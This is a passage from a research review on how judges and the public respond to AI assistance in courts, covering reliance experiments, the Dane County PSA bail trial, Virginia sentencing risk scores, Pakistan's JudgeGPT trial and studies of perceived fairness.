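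The researchers also excluded 948 of 1,735 people from the first experiment and 871 of 1,731 from the second for getting at least one question about the story wrong. Excluding careless readers is reasonable, but excluding half the sample may leave people who are unusually attentive and more inclined than most to rely on the facts of the case instead of on anyone's recommendation.

### Why the results conflict

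Most of Kennedy's professionals gave advice less than half the weight, while Green and Chen's lay participants gave the score more than half. The order of events may be one reason for the difference. The professionals had to commit to a forecast before receiving advice, so they had a number of their own to defend. Green and Chen's participants saw the score along with the description and could use it as a starting point, and half of those who described their strategy said they did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and the ways of measuring influence also differed.

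Expertise may also affect reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. People who know little about a task tend to rely more on AI, especially as the task gets harder. Many of Kennedy's respondents explained that they trusted their own experience, and one mentioned having practised law for almost 40 years. But experience justifies rejecting advice only if it has made a person better at the task, and Green and Chen's more confident participants tended to perform worse.

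Whom people follow also depends on the question. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and others, in which mock jurors considered a robbery and killing. The jurors took advice from both humans and AI but deferred more to the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence. This is consistent with Kennedy's finding that respondents were reluctant to follow an algorithm on punishment, but not with Watamura's own results.

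Feedback also differs between experiments and bail courts. In the speed-dating experiment by Ahn and colleagues, feedback changed how much people followed the AI. Bail judges can get feedback only about the people they release, so a judge who detains everyone with a high score will never learn when a high score was misleading.

Finally, experiments leave out most of what is at stake in court. Participants do not send anyone to jail, and no newspaper will blame them for a release that goes wrong. This matters because Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, attributes part of a recommendation's effect on judges to the protection from blame it gives them. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had no working AI, and the researchers made up the advice themselves.

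### When the tool becomes routine

Green and Chen's participants finished in 20 minutes on average, whereas a judge may use the same tool for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool.

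Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that such trials tend to mix together. Suppose a judge who has never used an AI tool decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly. On her first day with one, she gets 78 right, so the immediate effect is +8. A year later, she checks its output less carefully and gets 74 right. The habituation effect is the difference between using the tool after long exposure and using it for the first time, here −4. The global effect is the sum of these two effects, +4, which is what the court gains if it keeps the tool in use. Now suppose the tool breaks down and the judge, out of practice, gets only 66 right without it. The skilling effect is the difference between that result and the 70 she would have got right if she had never used the tool, here −4.

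A court that tested the tool only on the first day would expect twice the benefit it eventually got, and would not know that its judge was losing her skills. Habituation can also increase the benefit, if a judge gradually learns which kinds of case the tool handles badly. Early experience also seems to matter. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes left people sceptical of its later advice.

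Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled how a judge's responsiveness might change. By this they mean the chance that she follows a recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. In their models, it rises the more often she sees the tool's advice, falls if the tool labels too many people high risk for her to act on, and falls as she sees the tool make mistakes. The first of these can be written as

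$$J_{i+1} = b + f(s_i),$$

where $J_{i+1}$ is her responsiveness in the next case, $b$ her starting level, $s_i$ the share of her first $i$ cases in which she saw advice, and $f$ a function that rises with that share.

This creates a problem for trials that show a judge the score in only some of her cases. In an extreme version of the model, a judge ignores the score until she sees it in more than a certain share of cases, say 60%, and then always follows it. If a trial shows her the score in half of her cases, she ignores it throughout, and the researchers conclude that it has no effect. If the court then introduces it for every defendant, she follows it every time. Real judges are unlikely to be so mechanical, and Raji and Liu relied on theory and simulations rather than observing how judges change. But the example shows why even a well-run trial might not predict what happens when a court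 adopts a tool fully. To avoid the problem, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some judges to always have the tool, some to never have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times.

### Which remedies have been tested

One widely studied remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that have improved reliance, along with second opinions. Overall, though, they found mixed results. Seven studies reported that a method improved reliance, five that it made reliance worse, and six that it had no clear effect. The methods with no clear effect included showing people how uncertain the AI was.

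A judge can decide first without any new technology, by noting her provisional decision before she opens the score or asks for a draft. The note would also make her reliance measurable, because it shows where she changed her mind. But deciding first can lead to under-reliance, because a judge who has written down "detain" may look for reasons to stand by it. Schemmer's participants always answered first, and they then rejected correct advice in more than 60% of the cases where they had been wrong.

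Explanations have had uneven effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they increased how often people relied appropriately on an AI's advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But they did not help people catch mistakes. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

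Examples may simply make advice more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples followed correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered, but they were also less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Whether this helps overall depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the judge. In the example of the 100 cases, only the tool was right in 20 and only the judge was right in 10. If examples made Judge A switch ten percentage points more often in both groups, she would gain two correct answers and lose one. If the tool were less accurate than she was, the same change would lose her more correct answers than it gained.

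*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering supporting explanations only when a person's trust in the AI is low, on the reasoning that they can keep her from dismissing good advice while she is still sceptical enough to read them critically. Someone who already trusts the AI might accept any explanation that sounded plausible. A court could not easily copy this, since it would need to know how much a judge trusted the tool at that moment. What people say about their trust is only loosely related to what they do.

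It may also help to send people back to the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the evidence behind the advice more tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, so the people who checked the evidence may have been those who were already sceptical. A machine-made summary for a judge could link each sentence to the page of the file that supports it. The links would make checking quicker, but they would not lead her to a document that the summary had left out.

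In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score and structuring its use in bail and loan decisions. Almost all of these designs made people's predictions more accurate. With every design, though, people failed to adjust how much they relied on the score to how well it performed, and failed to judge its accuracy and their own correctly. They also continued to show racial bias in how they used the score. The participants were again lay people, but a court that tested only accuracy would have approved nearly all of these designs.

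## What sitting judges do with AI advice

Studies of sitting judges are much rarer than experiments with lay people, but they include two large field trials, one of a risk score in Wisconsin and one of a chatbot in Pakistan.

### The Dane County trial

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA at bail hearings and let researchers run the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the record behind them and a recommendation. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, so the researchers also know what it would have recommended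 when the judge did not see it.

Court commissioners, who handle first hearings in the county, made the decisions. The recommendation was either a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing, or cash bail. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the county.

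*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
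| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the advice still departed from it in about a quarter of cases. Most of these departures were lenient, because the PSA recommended cash bail more often than judges imposed it. The printout raised agreement with the advice by 5.6 percentage points, but judges imposed cash bail about as often with the printout (25.6%) as without it (25.2%). The printout seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many.

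### Comparing the judge with and without the tool

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The first kind is hard to count because no one can observe how a defendant who had to post cash would have behaved without that requirement, which is known as the selective labels problem.

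Randomisation solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 550 people in the first group and 560 in the second receive signature bonds and behave well. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If that number is 700, the judge demanded cash needlessly from 150 people in the first group and 140 in the second. If it is 800, the figures are 250 and 240. The difference is 10 in both cases, so the researchers can measure it without knowing how many people would behave well.

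They found no significant difference in either kind of mistake, or in the two combined. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

### The PSA and a language model on their own

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. When the judge demanded cash from someone the PSA would have released on a signature bond, the researchers could not observe how that person would have behaved under the PSA's decision. They therefore calculated a range, from the worst case, in which all of these people misbehave, to the best, in which none do. The PSA would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, especially from defendants who were not white.

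Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how one weighs the mistakes. For violent crime, the judges clearly did better than the PSA if a needless demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Many people would set the ratio much lower, and then it is unclear from the data which did better. But no weighting that the researchers tried clearly favoured the PSA.

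The scores do not fully explain this harshness, because a more lenient local policy would have called for cash bail less often with the same scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the cases. They gave it the information that goes into the PSA, told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges and made more mistakes overall. Newer models might do better, but with the same inputs they would also lack the police officer's account and the defence lawyer's arguments.

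### Why the advice made no difference

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The report confirms that commissioners moved towards the advice. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, for example, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout and 45% when the commissioner had one. But the printout did not significantly change the share of all defendants accused of a new crime (27% without it, 28% with it), missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

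Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that cash bail would change the conduct of only about 5% of defendants, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

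If that is right, better advice could have achieved very little. In the interim data, the printout changed about 56 decisions per 1,000, after allowing for changes in both directions. If 5% of those defendants responded to bail, the advice affected the behaviour of about three people in 1,000, too few for this trial to detect.

A score that predicts poorly explains both why crime and missed court dates stayed the same and why judges made as many mistakes as before. Bail's weak effect could explain only the first result. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged each decision by how the defendant would behave on a signature bond, so judges who moved towards good predictions would have made fewer mistakes even if bail deterred nobody.

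The design may also have hidden some of the effect. The same commissioners saw the printout in about half of their cases, and someone who has read hundreds of printouts may start to apply the PSA's logic without one. Raji and Liu's work suggests that judges might also respond more to a score they see in every case.

### Virginia's judges and the young

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts added risk scores to their sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just above and just below the cutoff where the recommendation changed. They had nearly identical risk, so a gap between their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points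 less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The advice influenced judges, but they followed it less than half the time when it favoured an alternative to incarceration. The courts incarcerated about as many people as they would have without the scores. Low-risk people got shorter sentences and high-risk people longer ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

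Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points, so judges protected young people from most of the tool's effect by departing from its recommendations.

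The judges may have known that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought he deserved another chance. A researcher who counted only reoffending would call many of these departures mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, because those studies counted differences in aims as errors. In the version they published in 2024, they describe the departures as systematic and suggestive of other objectives.

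### Race and departures from the advice

Judges can also depart from the advice unfairly. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities across Virginia, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

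A later study by Yi-Jen Ho examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's announcement of the results, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges treated Black and white defendants about equally on the basis of their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

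Ho also reports that about 14% of people reoffended when judges followed a recommendation against jail, compared with 25.7% when judges jailed the person anyway, and concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. The two rates alone do not show this. Judges may have jailed people who worried them because of information the tool did not have, and the higher rate may mean that they were often right to worry. Stevenson and Doleac avoid this problem by comparing people on either side of the cut-off. Their result weighs against Ho's conclusion, since they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

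In the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now requires a judicial officer, or another person responsible for the decision, to decide on bail, sentencing and parole. The judges in these studies already made the final decisions, so the rule would not have prevented the disparities Ho found.

### Which judges override well

An override helps if the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested how often this happens in bail decisions, using the random assignment of cases to 62 judges. In a 2023 version of their study, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

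Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the researchers looked for the cause. From the case reports, they collected facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state, and whether the alleged offence had aggravating features. They then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions using these facts as well. The extra facts improved its predictions for the good judges but worsened them for the others.

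The good judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating features or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, perhaps because they worried that these defendants would disappear, although the address did little to predict whether they would misbehave.

In the scheme from the beginning of this report, the good judges were using $U$, the relevant facts missing from the tool's data, while the weaker ones were responding to $\varepsilon$, the noise. Both groups had extra information and could have given a sensible-sounding reason for an override. With only 62 judges, the evidence is suggestive, but courts could act on it by recording the reason for each override and checking later which reasons had predicted outcomes, at least among the people their judges released.

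### Why judges resist scores

Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. This gives a judge a reason to ignore advice to release, but it could also make her welcome the advice as protection from blame, as in Albright's account of Kentucky. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentences, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as one explanation, that a low score may have made judges feel safer being lenient.

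Some judges find a score useless. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "worthless" and "a waste of time". Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this. After years of opposition, the state's sentencing commission had changed the tool so much that it mainly advised judges when to seek more information about a defendant, but in some counties judges already received a full report. Some judges also knew little about the tool because the commission's information had not reached them properly.

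These explanations call for different remedies. Training might help a judge who has never heard of a tool, but it will not help one who already has a better report and is probably right to ignore the tool.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of AI with judges involved JudgeGPT, a chatbot that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built with Pakistan's judiciary. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the ten most relevant passages to the model, which answers with footnotes. The judge can open a footnote to read the source.

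The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with practical assignments. It taught judges to use the tool to search for law, summarise and draft, with repeated instructions to check its answers against the sources.

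Access alone did little to get judges to use AI. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times on average and sent about 212 prompts, while those with the general course logged in about 10 times and sent 25. Yet both groups became more supportive of using AI in their work than the control group. As in Kennedy's survey of American lawyers and police officers, people's stated views on AI were a poor guide to how much they used it.

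### More cases resolved

Mehmood and colleagues compared the number of cases resolved in districts with larger and smaller shares of judges who had taken the targeted course in spring 2024, because Pakistan's court statistics cover districts rather than individual judges. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course. Compared with having no such judges, that share was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

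The size of the effect is a little surprising. If all the extra cases came from the trained fifth of judges, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases than before. But over roughly the first 40 weeks, judges with targeted training sent the chatbot only about five prompts a week. Perhaps those prompts helped with tasks that had been delaying cases, or the judges taught colleagues what they had learned. The comparison between districts may also overstate the effect, since it uses only one year of data after the training began. Mehmood and colleagues ran several checks, such as randomly reshuffling which judges counted as trained, and the increase held up.

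The figure also covers the tool and the targeted course together. Judges in the other two groups did not start their courses until 2025, after these statistics end, so the data cannot show how many more cases judges would resolve with JudgeGPT alone.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly, which is some evidence that judges did not become more careless as they worked faster. This evidence is limited because many mistakes never lead to an appeal, and higher courts have not yet decided enough of the appeals to show whether they overturn these judgments more often.

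The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that participants wrote before and after the training. A GPT model compared pairs of judgments by the same judge, with no label showing which came first, and rated their clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated some of the same pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

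The judgments did not get worse on this measure and may have improved. But the judges submitted them as part of their courses and may have chosen their best work. Comparing two texts also cannot show whether either judgment was right. If JudgeGPT's summary left out a witness, neither the model's comparison nor the lawyers' would reveal the omission.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Judges used nearly 60% of the prompts in the system's logs to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the outcome or the content and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to do something closer to judging, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input from her.

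That last fifth is larger than many courts would like. Quebec's guidelines, for example, forbid this kind of use. The share may not apply to judges elsewhere, but it suggests that some judges will ask a chatbot for a decision even when they have been taught that the decision is theirs.

Targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions that were not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The course had warned that models are especially likely to invent answers to such questions. Improving text is safer than summarising, because a judge who wrote a paragraph can see whether the new version still says what she meant, while a summary is harder to check.

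### Whether judges caught wrong answers

The trial did not measure whether judges noticed when JudgeGPT was wrong. Mehmood and colleagues report what judges asked and how often, but not how many answers contained errors, how many footnotes judges opened, or how many errors ended up in judgments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated how often participants in their hotel-review experiment kept a correct view against wrong advice, but that calculation is impossible for the judges without these figures.

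A researcher could still learn some of this from the logs by having lawyers find the mistakes in a sample of JudgeGPT's answers, then checking whether the judgments that followed repeated them. This would miss errors of omission unless the lawyers also read the case files, but it would show whether judges passed on wrong statements of law.

### Do judges rely too much on AI?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. They point out that judges often override the scores, that the Dane County trial found no effect on mistakes, and that Virginia's scores lost influence over time. They think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias.

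The evidence shows that judges don't always follow a score, but frequent overrides cannot show that they rely on a tool well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Dane County's judges followed the PSA 70% of the time. In the interim data, judges agreed with the PSA 70% of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice.

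Judges can over-rely on advice only in cases where it changes their decision. In Dane County, that was a net 56 cases per 1,000. If the advice was wrong in all 56, the judges relied on it too much every time it made a difference, even though they would still have overridden it in about a quarter of cases. The trial's null result makes that extreme case unlikely. It fits better with changes that were right about as often as they were wrong, as one would expect if the judges could not tell good advice from bad.

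D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that when a person has decided with AI's help, researchers cannot also observe what that person would have decided without it. They can compare averages between groups, but they cannot identify the individual cases in which a judge followed the advice and would have decided differently without it.

Averages can also hide judges who rely heavily on a tool. Some Virginia courts responded to the scores much more than others, and in Kentucky a lenient recommendation had a large effect on marginal cases. Some overrides reflect useful knowledge, others reflect noise, and others reflect a view about what young people deserve. If Angelova and colleagues are right that most judges override badly, many of those overrides are a sign that judges rely too little on the scores.

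As further evidence that scores have some effect, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 studies and found that introducing risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. A court that had been jailing 30% of people would then jail about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Even a solid estimate would show only that the tools influenced judges, since jailing could fall whether the advice they followed was good or bad.

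### From scores to fluent text

Judges may find it harder to ignore a chatbot than a score. A bail judge hears the case whether or not she has a PSA score, so she usually has her own view to set against it. Ignoring the score takes no extra work and may even save her a minute. A chatbot's summary saves her part of the work, which she would have to do herself if she ignored it. Judges' use of the two kinds of tool fits this explanation. Virginia's judges used their scores less over time, while Pakistani judges who had learned how to use JudgeGPT were still using it after 40 weeks, though less intensively than at first.

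Overrides are also harder to see when AI writes summaries or drafts. If a commissioner grants a signature bond against the PSA's advice, the court has a record of both the advice and the decision. But a judge who accepts an incomplete summary has not made a decision that anyone can count. She may also rewrite every sentence of a draft and still keep its factual mistake.

The timing of the advice also matters. In experiments on a legal task, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people gave less accurate verdicts when they saw wrong AI advice before judging than when they judged first. The participants could have relied on the testimony they were given instead. Judges at bail hearings can form a view before they look at a score, but a judge who starts with an AI summary gets her first impression of the case from it.

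Judges may do better with text than with scores, because they are trained to read closely and to distrust advocates, and a false citation is easier to check than a prediction about next month. The faulty orders in Mississippi and New Jersey show that such checks can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar errors judges caught in private. A court could test this by giving its judges closed files with AI summaries, some of which omit an important document, and counting how many judges find it in the file.

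## What parties and the public think of AI-assisted decisions

A defendant cannot see whether his judge understood a risk score or read beyond a summary, so he evaluates the procedure by what is visible to him, such as whether a person or a machine decided and whether anyone listened to him. Researchers mostly study such opinions by describing an imaginary case to members of the public and asking how fair it seems.

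Perceived fairness differs from both willingness to accept a loss and deserved trust. Willingness to accept a loss shows in what the loser does next, such as paying instead of appealing. Deserved trust depends on how the court works, regardless of what people think of it. A tenant may think her hearing was unfair but not appeal because she can't afford to, and she may be wrong about the hearing.

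### The gap between human and machine judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories in which a legal decision goes against a man. In the first, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, a court refuses him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he robs a bank, a teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum manslaughter sentence of 15 years.

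The researchers randomly varied three features of each story. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

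Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points less fair than the human, a difference Chen and co-authors call the human-AI fairness gap. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments, and in the second there was no clear sign that either raised ratings more for a human than for an algorithm.

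Together, the two improvements (0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582) were about as large as the gap in the second experiment (0.578). An algorithm that gave John a hearing and clear reasons seemed about as fair as a judge who did neither. This could matter for disputes that courts now decide on paper, where an algorithm might offer a hearing that no judge has time to hold. But a judge who also holds a hearing and gives clear reasons again seems fairer than the algorithm.

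The kind of case made more difference than who decided it. These are the average ratings in the first experiment:

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refund refused | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail refused | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Maximum sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 |

People thought it fairer for an algorithm to send John to prison for 15 years than for a human arbitrator to refuse him a refund. Perhaps they felt that he deserved the prison sentence and the refund, and let this affect their view of the procedure. If so, the ratings partly measure what people thought of the result. In the second experiment, two factors, who decided and whether John had a hearing, together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

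### Why the algorithm seemed less fair

To test whether the gap arose because a machine cannot listen or sympathise, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had had a chance to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and the chance to speak for only 2.0%.

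If doubts about accuracy cause much of the gap, good test results might narrow it. That would fit Wang's 2018 survey, in which most respondents preferred an algorithm to a human if the algorithm was more accurate. But participants who read the bail story were told that the algorithm predicted risk very accurately, and they still thought it less accurate than the judge. The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that no factor other than trust in legal authorities, which the researchers adjusted for, influenced both people's beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes machines, for example, may rate an algorithm as both inaccurate and unfair for that reason.

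Reasons written for the individual may help more than a flowchart. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested such reasons with 4,250 participants and three kinds of decision by public bodies. The revised version, *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that sufficiently individual reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap. This may be because people assume an official has looked at their case but want proof that a machine has.

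But a language model can write such reasons for almost any outcome, so the reasons could make a careless decision seem fair as easily as a careful one.

### Adding a human reviewer

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They included this last, hybrid procedure because most courts do not propose to let an algorithm decide alone.

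The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, both when she worked alone and when she had the algorithm's help (Hermstrüwer, 2026, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of the study for a talk). Each participant assessed only one version.

As before, people thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure eliminated this gap overall, even when the judge's review was brief.

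Smaller studies had similar findings. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 264 people that they rated hybrid decisions much like human ones, but AI decisions as significantly less fair. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues asked 1,127 carers in England about software that takes notes when a social worker assesses someone's needs. According to Sargeant, the carers trusted AI notes about as much as handwritten ones if the social worker checked them, but rated unchecked AI notes lower on every aspect of fairness.

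More human involvement can make a procedure seem fairer, though it did not in the court experiments. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people about procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and decisions about refugees. People thought a procedure was fairest when it combined an algorithm with a high degree of human involvement. An algorithm with little human involvement seemed about as fair as a fully human procedure, and an algorithm alone seemed least fair.

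### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that this insensitivity to how carefully the judge reviews a case could lead to "human-washing". The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company advertises small environmental gestures to hide how much it pollutes. A court human-washes a flawed algorithm when it adds a human who reviews its output only nominally, and people then accept the procedure as fair.

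Suppose two courts use the same tool, which recommends the wrong bail decision in 150 of 1,000 cases. In the first court, judges spend half an hour on each case and correct 100 of the errors. In the second, they spend one minute and correct 10. The second court makes 140 mistakes instead of 50, but its judges spend about 17 hours in total instead of 500. If the public considers both courts equally fair, the second court would not gain public approval by spending the other 483 hours.

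The experiments don't show that any court does this deliberately, or that people would be indifferent if they could compare the two courts. Someone who reads only about a brief review has to guess how long a review should take, and may assume that a judge knows when a case is easy. If each participant had seen both versions, more people might have preferred the thorough one.

People also have some reason to value even a brief review by a judge, because it leaves a person accountable for the decision. But that accountability helps the defendant mainly if he appeals and the appeal court catches what the judge missed.

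### Whom the hybrid procedure reassures

The hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer also reports that Black participants considered the hybrid procedures less fair than White participants did.

People will see a human reviewer as a safeguard only if they expect the reviewer to correct the machine's mistakes fairly. If a Black defendant expects both the judge and the tool to be biased against people like him, combining them will not reassure him much. Ho found a racial disparity in how Virginia's judges departed from a tool's advice, which gives some support to this worry.

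In another American survey, as Sargeant describes it, Anna Fine and colleagues (2025) asked 1,800 people about a judge who used no AI, used it as a supplement, or relied on it alone. Black respondents rated legitimacy and procedural justice somewhat higher overall than White and Hispanic respondents did. Respondents who thought the judge trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black respondents. Fine and colleagues suggest that some people may see AI as a way to correct human bias.

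The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Fine's higher ratings are an overall average that includes judges who used no AI, whereas the racial difference Hermstrüwer reports concerns hybrid procedures. The result for Black liberals suggests that Black respondents also differ among themselves. A court that surveyed the public and published only the average could easily miss the groups that trusted it least.

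Fine's respondents also rated the judge highest when she used no AI and lowest when she relied on AI alone. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a human reviewer closes the gap, and British evidence is even harder to reconcile with it.

### AI summaries in British tribunals

Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments about the Social Entitlement Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals over welfare benefits. In the first, with 1,186 people, AI summarised the bundle, the file of documents for the hearing. In the second, with 1,242 people, AI recorded and summarised the hearing itself. In neither did AI recommend an outcome. Sargeant gives these results:

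| Share who agreed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the bundle: the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summary of the bundle: the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summary of the hearing: the process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Summary of the hearing: the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

The second row counts only people who agreed strongly. AI also lowered ratings on every other dimension the researchers measured, including dignity, privacy and transparency. Many respondents commented that AI was a shortcut unworthy of a judge, or that it threatened people's chance to be heard. Some feared that the government could use it to manipulate cases.

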